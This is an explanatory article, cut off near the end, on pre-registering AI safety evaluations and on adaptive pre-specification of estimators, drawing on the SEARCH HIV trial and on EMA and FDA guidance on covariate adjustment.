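# Pre-registering AI safety evaluations that choose their scoring method from held-out data

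## Pre-specified analyses and what an AI safety evaluation leaves to choose

Pre-specification means fixing an analysis in writing, and ideally in code, before anyone can see the results. For decades, clinical trial investigators have finished a statistical analysis plan before learning which patients received the drug. Pre-registration adds a time-stamped copy in a registry, so that outsiders can check the final report against the plan. Few AI safety evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do harmful things or will do them when asked, have such a plan. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reports a study that did have one, and calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in the field.

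An evaluator who fixes every detail in advance may commit to a bad scoring method. Suppose the plan specifies a program that labels each answer harmful or harmless, and the program turns out to mislabel a new model's answers. The evaluator must then either publish an unreliable score or break the plan. Leaving the scoring open would let the evaluator pick a better program later, but also pick whichever one gives the hoped-for result. Some clinical trials take a middle course called adaptive pre-specification, in which the investigators fix in advance a rule that picks one method from a short list once the data are in. Could an AI safety evaluation choose its scoring method this way without letting the evaluator steer the result?

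### How choices turn into false findings

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices open to an analyst, who can use any of them to steer towards a wanted result. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term for decisions such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine.

A short calculation shows why such decisions matter. Take a drug that does nothing, and test it in the usual way, which allows a 5% chance of declaring an effect when there is none. Statisticians call that mistake a type I error, or a false positive. A single analysis has a 95% chance of avoiding it. Ten independent analyses all avoid it with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the chance of at least one false positive is

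1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

An analyst who runs all ten on a drug that does nothing, and publishes only the one that "worked", therefore has a 40% chance of having something to publish. This is selective reporting, which means publishing some analyses, outcomes or runs and leaving out others because of what they showed. Real analyses of one dataset overlap, so ten of them usually give a figure below 40%, but analysts rarely have only ten options. When Simmons and colleagues simulated four common freedoms together, 61% of their samples produced a false positive. None of this requires dishonesty, because someone who has several reasonable options and hopes for a particular answer will tend to think the option that gives that answer is the most reasonable.

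Researchers can easily try many versions of an experiment on an AI model because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, as Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of one experiment, on whether a stray number sways a language model's estimates, and different versions supported opposite conclusions. Horton and colleagues had argued in 2023 that registration loses its point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro replies that this low cost makes an undisclosed search through versions so easy, which seems right. Other people who rerun the published version still cannot see the versions that the author abandoned.

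### What a plan prevents, and what it costs

A plan prevents investigators from steering the result only to the extent that it removes their choice of analysis. Under guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration adopted in 1998, investigators finish the plan before "breaking the blind" (learning who received which treatment), and only analyses planned in the trial's protocol count as confirmatory. Kahan, Forbes and Cro (2020), in *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking*, warn that a plan that names a method without its details still lets investigators try several versions of it. They suggest writing the computer code in advance as a check, because a plan is unfinished if the investigators cannot write the code for it.

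Pre-specification commits researchers to an analysis before they know whether it suits the data. *Data Adaptive Pre-Specification for Experimental and Observational Data* (Petersen, Balzer and colleagues, 2014) describes two problems this can cause. In a randomised trial, analysts can make the result more precise by adjusting for some characteristic of the patients, such as their health at the start. If they commit to an uninformative characteristic, they lose precision and may miss a real effect. In observational data, where nobody assigned the treatment at random, a poor choice can bias the result itself. Researchers usually respond by departing from the plan, which Vaccaro allows if they disclose and justify the change. But they have seen the results by then, so readers must take the justification on trust.

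### The quantity and the method

The harm from a late choice depends on what the choice changes. An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, and an estimator is a procedure that turns data into an estimate of it. Suppose investigators want to know how much a drug lowers blood pressure after twelve weeks, on average, in everyone assigned to take it, compared with everyone assigned a placebo. That difference is the estimand. One estimator subtracts one group's average from the other's. Another adjusts for each patient's blood pressure on the day they joined before comparing the groups. Both estimate the same quantity, but the second usually comes closer because it removes differences between patients that the drug did not cause. If the investigators instead measure at two weeks, or drop the patients who stopped taking their pills, they are estimating a different quantity.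 The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) therefore calls for investigators to define the estimand before the trial and then select an estimator to match.

The same distinction applies to AI safety testing, where a common score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit harmful output that count as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate and ask what underlying quantity it estimates. Two rates may differ because one model is safer, or because two teams defined success differently, used different requests or allowed different numbers of attempts. Comparing rates measured in different ways is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

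Any procedure that uses data to settle a choice needs a candidate set, which lists the options, and a selection rule, which states the criterion for picking one. Kahan and colleagues ask that the rule be deterministic, so that any two people who follow it make the same choice, but they add that some deterministic rules still produce biased estimates. A fixed rule can also change the question being answered. Vaccaro gives an example of a legitimate staged plan in which researchers switch to harder items if a model gets more than 90% of the items right in a pilot. This rule leaves no room for discretion, but a score on the harder items answers a different question from a score on the easier ones. By contrast, switching between the two blood-pressure estimators would have changed only the precision of the answer.

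### Choosing with data and testing with data

Held-out data are data that an analyst keeps apart while building or tuning a method. The analyst can use them to choose the method that does best on data not used to build any of the candidates, or to estimate how well a method already chosen will do on new cases. Cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce data. The analyst splits the data into, for example, ten parts, builds each method on nine and scores it on the tenth, repeats this until every part has been used for scoring, and averages the scores.

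The data used to choose a scoring method cannot also be used, without correction, to report how accurate that method is. If ten automated judges label 100 answers harmful or harmless by tossing a coin, each will match human labels about half the time, but the best of the ten will, by luck, match about 58 on average. Picking that judge does no damage, since all ten are equally useless, but reporting its accuracy as 58% is misleading because it will match only about 50 of the next 100.

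Real methods behave the same way. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tuned classification programs on pure noise, where the true error rate is 50%. The selected setting still had a cross-validated error below 30% in 18.5% of datasets for one kind of program and in 38% for another. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried 124 variants of such programs on data from two cancers, with the labels scrambled so that there was nothing to learn. The lowest error rate had a median of 31% for one cancer and 41% for the other.

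One fix is to split the data. An evaluator with 300 human-labelled answers might pick a judge on 150 of them and measure the winner's accuracy, once, on the other 150, though this leaves fewer labels for each step. Another fix is nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection in each round and scores the winner on data not used to select it. In Varma and Simon's simulations, this gave error rates very close to those on fresh data.

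### From test items to decision

Gringras listed 29 researcher degrees of freedom when planning a single study of AI safety scores. Most of an evaluator's choices belong to one of seven parts, which come in the following order. The example used here is a test of whether a new model would help someone make a dangerous chemical.

1. The test items are the questions or tasks. The evaluator chooses their topics, difficulty, number and format. When Gringras compared multiple-choice items with open-ended versions of the same items, measured safety typically moved by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats also needed different scoring, so the gap belongs to format and scoring together. Evaluators decide, too, how many items to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, suggests hiding some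 of them, because public questions can leak into the training data of later models.

2. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training) and effort that go into bringing out what a model can do. The evaluator chooses the wording of prompts, how long the model may work on a task, and whether the safeguards of the finished product stay switched on. With little effort, a capable model gets a low score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the worst behaviour that testers find as only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

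3. The number of runs matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The evaluator chooses how many answers to collect, when to stop, and whether to try again after a refusal or a crash.

4. The judge is the person, program or language model that labels each output, for instance as harmful or harmless. The evaluator chooses the judge, its version and its instructions. Human judges are slow and automated ones make mistakes, so an evaluator may collect anchor labels, which are human labels on a random sample of outputs. They define the quantity that an automated judge should approximate. The choice can decide the result: if Gringras had replaced a language-model judge with a keyword search for refusals, four of five exploratory findings would have appeared from nowhere, reversed or grown too large.

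5. The metric is the formula that turns labelled outputs into a score. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has an independent 2% chance of success. The attack success rate per attempt is 2%. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Both figures are correct. The first describes a user who asks once, and the second an attacker with a free afternoon. The evaluator may also report only the help that a model gives beyond what a web search would provide.

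6. The threshold is the score at which a label or a decision changes. If a judge grades answers from 1 to 10, someone has to say where "harmful" begins. The evaluation as a whole needs a limit as well, say 10% harmful answers, above which the developer treats the model as dangerous.

7. The decision is what the developer or regulator then does: release the model, add safeguards or wait. Here the open choice is how to treat uncertainty. Sixteen harmful answers out of 200 make 8%, which is under the limit. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data, runs from about 5% to 13%. The model passes if the score alone must fall below 10%, and fails if the whole interval must.

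The people who make these choices often have a stake in the outcome. A developer usually gains from a low danger score, which clears the way to release. A critic, a rival or a researcher who wants their own attack to look effective may gain from a high one. Trial statisticians watch most closely for false positives because drug companies hope to find an effect. An AI developer hopes to find none, and a small sample, half-hearted elicitation or a lenient judge all make that result more likely. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that in studies of harmful capabilities a missed danger is worse than a false alarm, and recommends samples large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect at least 95% of the time. A plan that only held type I error to 5% would leave the developer free to test too little.

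## The SEARCH HIV trial: a fixed rule that lets the data choose the estimator

Statisticians worked out adaptive pre-specification in detail for SEARCH, a trial of HIV testing and treatment that ran in rural Kenya and Uganda from 2013 to 2017. The investigators enrolled 32 communities of about 10,000 people each and offered everyone an HIV test at the start. In 16 communities, they repeated the tests every year and offered immediate treatment to anyone with HIV. The other 16, the control group, followed national treatment guidelines, which at first reserved treatment for patients whose count of CD4 immune cells had fallen. The main outcome was the share of HIV-negative people aged 15 or over who acquired the virus within three years.

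About 320,000 people lived in these communities, but the investigators assigned whole communities to the two arms, so the main comparison rests on 32 numbers. The outcome was also rare. *Statistical Analysis Plan for SEARCH Phase I* (Balzer, Havlir and colleagues, 2018) assumed that 1% of the control group would become infected in three years, or about 27 of the 2,700 people per community whose final HIV status the investigators expected to know.

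A community where many people already have HIV will have more new infections with or without the intervention. To reduce such differences between the trial arms, the investigators chose the 16 best-matched pairs from 54 candidate communities, based on region, population density, occupations, trading centres and migration. They randomly assigned one community in each pair to the intervention. They could not match on HIV prevalence because they did not yet know it.

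They could still adjust for prevalence or another variable in the analysis. *Adaptive Pre-specification in Randomized Trials With and Without Pair-Matching* (Balzer, van der Laan and Petersen, 2015) mentions region, the share of men who are circumcised (circumcision lowers their risk of infection) and the amount of virus circulating in the community. With 32 data points, a model that adjusts for everything will fit chance patterns, and nobody could be sure in advance which single variable would help most.

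### Adjusting without changing the question

The investigators first fixed the estimand. Write Y_j(1) for the three-year incidence (the share newly infected) that community j would have with the intervention, and Y_j(0) for its incidence without it. The estimand is

ψ(1) / ψ(0), where ψ(a) = [Y_1(a) + … + Y_32(a)] / 32.

This is the average incidence if all 32 communities received the intervention, divided by the average if none did. A ratio of 0.70 would mean 30% fewer infections. Nobody can observe this ratio directly, because each community received only one of the two programmes.

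The unadjusted estimator divides the average incidence in the 16 intervention communities by the average in the 16 controls. Even with random assignment, one arm may get more of the high-prevalence communities by chance. If the intervention arm does, the programme looks worse than it is. An adjusted estimator uses the data to model how incidence rises with prevalence, predicts every community's incidence with and without the intervention, and averages each set of predictions over all 32 communities. It estimates the same ratio, but chance differences between the arms affect it less. The prediction model need not be correct, because under random assignment a poor model mainly makes the estimate less precise.

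Not every method of adjustment has this property. *Defining and estimating effects in cluster randomized trials* (Benitez, Petersen and colleagues, 2023) compared several methods on simulated trials and found that some estimate different quantities. In one simulation, the ratio of average incidences was 0.83, but a common adjustment method targets the ratio of geometric means, which was 0.81. The choice between weighting clusters equally and weighting individuals equally can matter far more. In the paper's reanalysis of a trial in 20 health facilities that aimed to prevent deaths among preterm infants, the intervention cut deaths by 19% if each facility counted equally and by 34% if each infant did. A rule that picked whichever of these estimates had the smaller variance would also determine which effect the trial reported. SEARCH's investigators therefore specified in the plan that each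 community would count equally in the primary analysis, and used the data to choose only the adjustment.

### The candidates and the score

The plan listed three outcome regressions, which are models that predict a community's outcome from its arm and its characteristics. One used baseline HIV prevalence, one used male circumcision coverage, and one used the arm alone.

A propensity score is the probability that a community receives the intervention, given its characteristics. In SEARCH that probability was 0.5 by design, but estimating it can still improve precision. If the intervention communities happen to have more circumcised men, the estimated score will reflect the imbalance, and the analysts can correct for it. To estimate the score, the analysts could adjust for the variable that the outcome regression had not used, or for none. If the unadjusted outcome regression performed best,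 they would leave the propensity score unadjusted as well. These restrictions left at most five estimators.

The analysts compared the candidate estimators by cross-validation, leaving out one matched pair of communities in each round. They fitted every model to 15 pairs and tested it on the sixteenth. If they had split the data by person, neighbours would have ended up in both the fitting data and the test data, so the two would not have been independent.

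To score the candidates they used the influence curve, which gives roughly how far each unit pushes an estimate from its true value. For a plain average of N numbers, it is each number minus the average, and the variance of the average is the sample variance of those differences divided by N. SEARCH used the same idea with prediction errors. For community j and arm a,

IC_j(a) = [1(A_j = a) / P(A_j = a)] × [Y_j − Ŷ_j(a)].

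Here Y_j is the observed incidence, Ŷ_j(a) is the incidence that the model predicts in arm a, and P(A_j = a) is the probability of being in that arm. The term 1(A_j = a) equals 1 if the community was in arm a and 0 if it was not. With a probability of 0.5, the formula simply doubles the prediction error. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, and for the logarithm of the ratio the two arms combine as

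IC_j = IC_j(1) / ψ̂(1) − IC_j(0) / ψ̂(0),

where the hats mark estimates. Averaging IC_j over the two communities in each pair gives 16 values, D_1 to D_16, and

estimated variance = (sample variance of D_1, …, D_16) / 16.

A model that predicts well has small errors and therefore a small variance. The selection then runs as follows.

1. Leave out one pair. Fit the three outcome regressions to the other 15 pairs, with the propensity score held at 0.5, and calculate D for the missing pair under each candidate.

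2. Repeat this for all 16 pairs. Average the squared values of D for each candidate, and keep the outcome regression with the smallest average.

3. Keep that regression fixed and go through the pairs again, this time comparing the candidates for the propensity score in the same way.

4. Fit the winning combination to all 16 pairs, and calculate the effect and its confidence interval.

The last step uses targeted maximum likelihood estimation, or TMLE, which starts from the outcome regression's predictions and corrects them with the propensity score. On the log-odds scale (the logit), the correction for arm a is

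logit Ŷ*_j(a) = logit Ŷ_j(a) + ε_a / P̂(A_j = a).

The analysts estimate ε_1 and ε_0 by regressing the observed outcomes on the inverse propensity scores, with the original predictions as an offset. They average the corrected predictions under each arm over all the communities and divide one average by the other. If they leave the propensity score at 0.5, the correction is zero because the outcome regression already contains a term for the arm.

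### A worked example

Suppose the first round of selection gives these invented figures, with the scores already divided by 16 so they can be read as variances.

| Outcome regression adjusts for | Cross-validated variance | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.040 | 0.62 |
| Male circumcision | 0.034 | 0.70 |
| HIV prevalence | 0.026 | 0.80 |

HIV prevalence wins. In the second round, suppose that leaving the propensity score at 0.5 keeps the variance at 0.026, while estimating it from circumcision lowers it to 0.024. Circumcision wins that round. Fitted to all 16 pairs, the combination might give a ratio of 0.81, again with a variance of 0.024. The plan calls for a t-distribution with 15 degrees of freedom, which makes the 95% confidence interval

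exp(ln 0.81 ± 2.13 × √0.024), or about 0.58 to 1.13.

The interval includes 1, so this trial has not shown an effect. The unadjusted ratio of 0.62, with an interval of about 0.40 to 0.95, would have counted as a success. An investigator who could choose the estimator after seeing the results might well have reported it. The rule prevents this because it selects the estimator without using the column of estimated ratios.

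### Why the rule is hard to steer

The score consists of squared errors. Swapping the labels of the two arms would turn a benefit into an equally large harm and change the sign of every D, but the squares would stay the same, so the rule would choose the same candidate. The size of the effect affects the score only slightly, through the estimated averages that divide the errors. An investigator who hopes for a positive result therefore gains little from knowing the rule, unless they can also predict which variable will both reduce the variance and move the estimate in the direction they want.

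The investigators still write the candidate set. Someone who had seen the outcomes by arm could calculate all the estimates first, then list only the candidates that led to a welcome one, so the list has to be written before anyone can compare the arms. In *Machine learning to optimize precision in the analysis of randomized trials*, Balzer, van der Laan and Petersen (2025) also insist that the list always include the unadjusted estimator. Analysts can then use it if no variable helps, so a poor set of candidates does little damage.

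The SEARCH investigators did not let the data decide choices that could have changed the answer itself. These included how to define who had moved away, how to treat people who died, and how to handle people who missed the final test. Missing measurements mattered a good deal for one secondary outcome, the share of people with HIV whose treatment had suppressed the virus. Balzer, van der Laan and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Stage TMLE to reduce bias and improve efficiency in cluster randomized trials*, estimated this share at 79.0% in the intervention arm and 67.8% in the control arm. Without a correction for missing measurements, the estimates would have been 85.2% and 75.8%. A rule that minimised variance would not show which pair is right.

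### Locking the plan and running it live

Before applying the procedure to the trial, the team tested it on simulated trials with 32 communities each, and the analysis plan reports results from 500 of these for each scenario. When the intervention cut infections by about 30%, the adaptive estimator detected the effect in 88% to 91% of trials and the unadjusted one in 81% to 83%. When the intervention did nothing, the adaptive estimator falsely detected an effect in 5% of trials and the unadjusted one in 3%. With only 500 trials, either of these false-positive rates could be off by about two percentage points.

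Balzer and colleagues then locked the plan and the computer code while Balzer, the trial's main statistician, still did not know which communities had received the intervention. By their account, this was also before anyone had measured the outcomes. As a last check, they shuffled the arm labels among the communities in the real data, ran the whole primary analysis, and repeated this many times. No more than 5% of the repetitions gave a significant result, and all of these were false positives because shuffled labels cannot have a real effect. Each repetition included the selection step, so the check would have revealed any excess false positives caused by choosing among estimators.

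On 6 April 2018 the team met by video conference. Balzer shared her screen, loaded the data with the true labels and ran the code. Everyone learned at the same moment whether the intervention had worked and which variables the rule had selected, so nobody could look at the result privately and try something else first.

Outsiders have less evidence to rely on. The public copy of the plan is dated 27 November 2017 but went online in August 2018, after the unblinding. In that copy, the primary analysis uses the simple proportion of people newly infected in each community, and only a sensitivity analysis corrects for missed tests. But Balzer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the pre-specified primary analysis included the correction. A later version of the plan might explain the difference, but these two documents are not enough to confirm that.

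### What SEARCH found

The intervention did not measurably reduce new infections. *What do the Universal Test and Treat trials tell us* (Havlir, Lockman and colleagues, 2020) gives annual rates of 0.25 infections per 100 people in the intervention arm and 0.27 in the control arm. The adaptive analysis put the ratio at 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.17. The two programmes had become more alike than the investigators had planned, because the control communities also received thorough testing at the start and national guidelines soon extended treatment to many more people.

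Other outcomes did improve. The main trial report, *HIV Testing and Treatment with the Use of a Community Health Approach* (Havlir, Balzer and colleagues, 2019), found that tuberculosis or death was about 21% less common among people with HIV in the intervention arm than in the control arm. Blood pressure was under control in 47% of adults with hypertension in the intervention arm and 37% in the control arm.

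The null result on the main outcome is some evidence that the rule had not become a way to get a positive result. It also shows why precision matters when a trial finds no effect. The interval from the primary analysis rules out a 30% reduction in infections, but an unadjusted analysis that ignored the matched pairs would have given an interval of 0.66 to 1.45, which does not.

In 2025, Balzer and colleagues reported that the primary analysis was nearly five times as precise as the unadjusted estimator, meaning that its estimated variance was about a fifth as large. They also reported gains of 2.6 times for tuberculosis, 1.8 times for hypertension control and none for viral suppression. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the adaptive choice, because the unadjusted analysis also ignores the matched pairs. The 2021 figures from Balzer and colleagues make it possible to separate the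 effects of matching and adjustment. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give the gain over an analysis that uses neither. The last column divides the gain from both by the gain from matching alone.

| Outcome | Matching only | Adjustment only | Both | Added by adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV incidence | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Tuberculosis or death | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
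| Hypertension control | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Viral suppression | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the gain therefore came from the matched design, which the investigators had chosen before the trial began. After they accounted for the pairs, adaptive adjustment cut the remaining variance for HIV incidence by about a third. *Geographic pair matching in large-scale cluster randomized trials* reanalyzes two other large trials and reports that matching by location alone often more than doubled precision.

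### Later trials and simulations

The team has since used the method in the primary analyses of more than a dozen trials. Balzer and colleagues give results for eight of them, all in rural Kenya and Uganda. A gain of 1.11 means the unadjusted estimator's variance was 1.11 times the adaptive estimator's.

| What the trial tested | People | Gain, main outcome | Gain, secondary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
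| Alcohol counselling for people with HIV | 401 | 1.11 | 1.64 |
| Flexible HIV care for people who travel often | 201 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Payment for attending a hypertension clinic | 199 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Hypertension care by telehealth | 200 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Choice of HIV prevention, recruits from the community | 429 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Choice of HIV prevention, antenatal clinics | 400 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
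| Choice of HIV prevention, outpatient departments | 403 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Choice of HIV prevention, with an injectable drug | 984 | 1.23 | 1.29 |

These gains are much smaller than SEARCH's. On the main outcome, half of the trials gained 11% or less, which is worth about as much as enrolling 11% more people. The winning estimator varied from trial to trial, and often between two outcomes of the same trial, which supports the view that investigators would have struggled to guess it. The choice hardly moved the results. Adaptive and unadjusted estimates never differed by more than two percentage points, or by 0.02 where the trial reported a ratio. (One outcome was blood pressure, where the difference was 0.3 points.)

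The rule selects a candidate for its small estimated variance, so the winner's estimated variance will nearly always be smaller than the unadjusted one, even if no candidate is truly more precise. Balzer and colleagues stress that they never lost precision in these trials, but this selection effect makes that result less impressive, and a gain of 1.03 could easily be luck.

Simulations avoid this problem because researchers set the true effect and can measure how far each estimate is from it. *Adaptive Selection of the Optimal Strategy to Improve Precision and Power* (Balzer, Cai and colleagues, 2022; published in *Biometrics* in 2024) simulated 5,000 trials of 500 people in each of several settings. Each person had five measured characteristics, which affected the outcome additively or through more complicated combinations. The outcome was either yes-or-no or continuous. The candidates included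 methods that can adjust for many variables at once, such as penalised regression, which shrinks the weight of unhelpful variables.

The adaptive estimator's average squared error was 20% to 43% below that of the unadjusted estimator. Since this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of participants, a trial could reach the same precision with 20% to 43% fewer people. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 94% to 97% of simulated trials. A more limited version, which could adjust for only one variable in each of its two models, would need 2% to 40% fewer people. These reductions depend on how well the simulated characteristics predict the outcome, and the eight real trials suggest that good predictors are often hard to find.

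### Testing the claims

Balzer and colleagues described the method in 2025 as "guaranteed not to harm precision", which holds for large samples but can fail in small ones. In their own simulations, when none of the five characteristics was related to a continuous outcome, the adaptive estimator's squared error was 0.3% to 0.6% larger than the unadjusted estimator's. This happened because the rule sometimes picked a useless variable that had looked helpful by chance. In small samples, the loss is likely to be slight if the candidates are simple.

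A more serious concern is that the search could make the results look more certain than they are. The usual variance formula assumes that the analysts chose the winning estimator in advance. If the search makes the estimated variance too small, the confidence intervals will be too narrow and the false positive rate will rise above 5%. The paper's appendix covers 16 settings in which the treatment had no effect. Averaged over these, the false positive rate was 4.8% for the unadjusted estimator, 4.7% for the one-variable adaptive version and 5.4% for the more flexible version. The flexible version's rate reached 6.1% in its worst setting, which is too high to attribute to chance in 5,000 trials. Adjusting for a single variable fixed in advance also gave a rate of 6.1% in one setting, so selection is not the only possible cause.

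Analysts who want more protection can also use the cross-validated variance for the final confidence interval. In Balzer and colleagues' experience, this has made intervals wider than necessary, but they warn that it may not always do so with more aggressive machine learning methods. The later trials in their table all used the standard formula.

Small trials give the rule less data to choose with, so for trials with few independent units, Balzer and colleagues recommend a handful of simple models that each adjust for at most one variable, as SEARCH did. Simulations by Benitez and colleagues, which had only 20 clusters (groups that the investigators assign together, like SEARCH's communities), give this advice some support. Adaptive adjustment raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 18% to 99% and kept the false-positive rate below 5%. The gain was that large because the simulated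 variables predicted the outcome unusually well. Two established methods that adjusted for six variables at once had false-positive rates of 8% and 16%. With few units, adjusting for a long list of variables fixed in advance can therefore be worse than using a fixed rule to choose one or two.

Even a sound rule for choosing an estimator can change the estimate substantially in a small group. Balzer and colleagues reanalysed an older trial that had compared HIV drug treatments in 2,113 people. Overall, adaptive adjustment cut the variance by a third to a half and barely changed the estimates. But among the 109 women under 30, it changed the estimated effect on CD4 count from a loss of 14 cells per cubic millimetre to a gain of 37, with wide confidence intervals that both included zero. For a related yes-or-no outcome in the same women, the estimated ratio rose from 1.05 to 1.35, and the adjusted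 interval no longer included 1. Both estimators target the same quantity, but the choice between them determined whether this second result was statistically significant, so an analyst free to choose afterwards could have reported either.

An analyst can also regain that freedom by choosing the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In ordinary cross-validation, the seed determines which people fall into which fold, so a different seed can change the winner when two candidates are close. SEARCH avoided this problem because it left out each of 16 pairs in turn, which involves no randomness. Six of the eight later trials used ten random folds, where an analyst could in principle try several seeds and keep the best result. Balzer and colleagues therefore advise investigators to set the seed in the code they lock and to record the software version. With random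 folds, the rule needs a fixed seed to be deterministic, as Kahan and colleagues require.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the people who developed the method. Balzer is an author of every simulation and trial analysis described here and was also SEARCH's main statistician. The team has published its code, and the data from the older drug trial are public, so others can check at least that analysis. The FDA and its European counterpart both endorse adjusting for baseline variables, but that general endorsement is not an independent test of this method for choosing the adjustment.

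## What drug regulators allow, and how often trials keep to their plans

Drug regulators in Europe and the United States encourage companies to adjust for baseline variables, or covariates, but are much warier of letting companies use a trial's own data to choose them. SEARCH tested a way of delivering care, so its investigators didn't have to defend a drug application. A company seeking approval for a drug might struggle to convince a regulator that an analysis using a rule like SEARCH's is sound.

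### The European guideline

The *Guideline on adjustment for baseline covariates in clinical trials* (2015), from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), is mostly about confirmatory trials, the late-stage trials that companies run to show that a drug works. The company must name in the protocol every covariate it will adjust for in the primary analysis. It should include only a few, and justify each from earlier trials or on clinical grounds. It should not add a covariate because the two groups turn out to differ on it, since in a properly randomised trial such a difference is almost certainly due to chance.

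The EMA prefers short lists of covariates because simple models are more stable and their assumptions are easier to check. If nobody knows which covariates matter, it recommends a simple model with few or none. This is safe, but it gives up the precision that SEARCH's investigators were trying to gain.

A company that learns something new during the trial may still change its covariates if it does so before any unblinding and explains why in the statistical analysis plan. The EMA's 2013 draft of the guideline called for a formal protocol amendment. Industry groups asked to record such changes in the analysis plan instead, and the agency agreed.

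Section 6 of the guideline covers choosing covariates from the trial's own data. The draft advised against any method that picks the covariates most strongly associated with the outcome. In the final version, the EMA advises against methods that do this "retrospectively", and only in confirmatory trials. It also says that companies should justify a covariate's relevance "from a source other than the current dataset". Without that advice, the word "retrospectively" might leave room for a rule that investigators fix before they compare the arms. SEARCH's investigators could have justified their candidates from other sources, since prevalence and circumcision were known to affect infection rates, but not their final choice between them, which came from the trial's own data. A European drug company that proposed the same rule would go against the guideline's advice.

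### An objection from three statisticians

Three American academics, Alisa Stephens, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Victor De Gruttola, objected to this part of the draft in comments that the EMA published in its *Overview of comments received on 'Guideline on adjustment for baseline covariates'* (2015). They agreed that a trial should produce an unbiased estimate, but pointed out that an unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth if it is imprecise. Adaptive methods may find covariates, or transformations of them, that predict the outcome better than anything the investigators would have listed.

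They also answered the two usual worries about such methods. The first is that searching through models raises the false-positive rate. They wrote that suitable estimators can avoid this in large trials if the number of candidate models is not too large for the sample. In small trials, analysts can use randomisation inference, which compares the real result with those from many random reassignments of the treatment labels. The SEARCH team used the same idea when it shuffled the arm labels to check its code.

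The second worry is that analysts will choose the covariates that make the drug look good. The three academics suggested hiding the treatment labels from whoever makes the choice. Alternatively, the company could give each arm's data to a separate team, which would build a model without seeing the other arm. They preferred two teams because an analyst who sees all the outcomes may be able to guess which patients took the drug, for example if it works very well.

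One of their examples was a trial that compared two HIV drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine. One group had 100 deaths and the other had 88, for a relative risk of 0.78 and a p-value of 0.09. Adjusting for three baseline variables changed the relative risk to 0.63 and the p-value to 0.003. The trial's published report described these variables as pre-specified, but did not mention which others the investigators had considered or whether they had tried several models. Readers therefore could not judge how far to trust that description.

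The EMA replied in one sentence that its guideline was about confirmatory trials, where "important covariates should already be known". This is reasonable for most new drugs, because a company has usually run smaller trials in similar patients first. A regulator can also check a list of three named covariates more easily than it can check that two teams never spoke. The simulations by Balzer and colleagues also give some support for caution, since their more flexible procedure had a false-positive rate slightly above 5%.

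But the reply did not address the argument that analysts can choose covariates without knowing how the choice affects the result. It also assumes knowledge that investigators may lack. The winners varied across the eight trials after SEARCH, which suggests this. AI evaluators may have a similar problem when a new model writes in a style that no earlier model used.

### The American guidance

The FDA is more permissive in its guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023). The guidance is not binding, and a company may choose not to adjust for covariates. If it does, it should specify "the detailed procedures" before any unblinding of comparative data. The FDA suggests that companies find covariates in the scientific literature or earlier trials.

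A selection rule written in code could reasonably count as a detailed procedure, though the FDA does not say whether it would. The FDA advises companies that want to use "data-adaptive covariate selection" to discuss it with the review division, which will assess their drug. The guidance does not cover machine learning. An American company could therefore propose SEARCH's method, but would not know in advance whether the FDA would accept it.

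The FDA is firmer about the estimand, and gives an invented example to show how adjustment can change it. The example uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Half the patients in it have a certain biomarker.

| Patients | Success on the drug | Success on placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the biomarker | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 |
| Without the biomarker | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 |
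| All patients | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 |

The drug multiplies the odds of success by 8 in each half of the patients, but by only 4.8 in all of them together. Both figures are correct, and the gap comes from how odds ratios work, so it would remain in a trial of any size. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, would estimate 8.0 if the analysts included the biomarker and 4.8 if they left it out. A rule for whether to include it would therefore determine which of these two effects the trial estimates, even if everyone thought the rule only selected a covariate.

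The FDA wants companies to state in advance which of the two effects they are estimating. It also describes a way to adjust for the biomarker and still estimate the overall odds ratio of 4.8. As in SEARCH, the analysts predict every patient's outcome under each treatment, average the predictions for each treatment, and calculate the odds ratio from those averages.

### Scores built from earlier trials

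The EMA has accepted one method in which researchers use data to make most of the analysis choices, as long as the data come from outside the trial. Its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) covers this three-step procedure.

1. The company trains a model on past patients who received placebo or another control treatment. The model predicts how a patient will do on that treatment from characteristics measured at the start.

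2. The company estimates how much precision the predictions will add, and uses this to decide how many patients the new trial needs.

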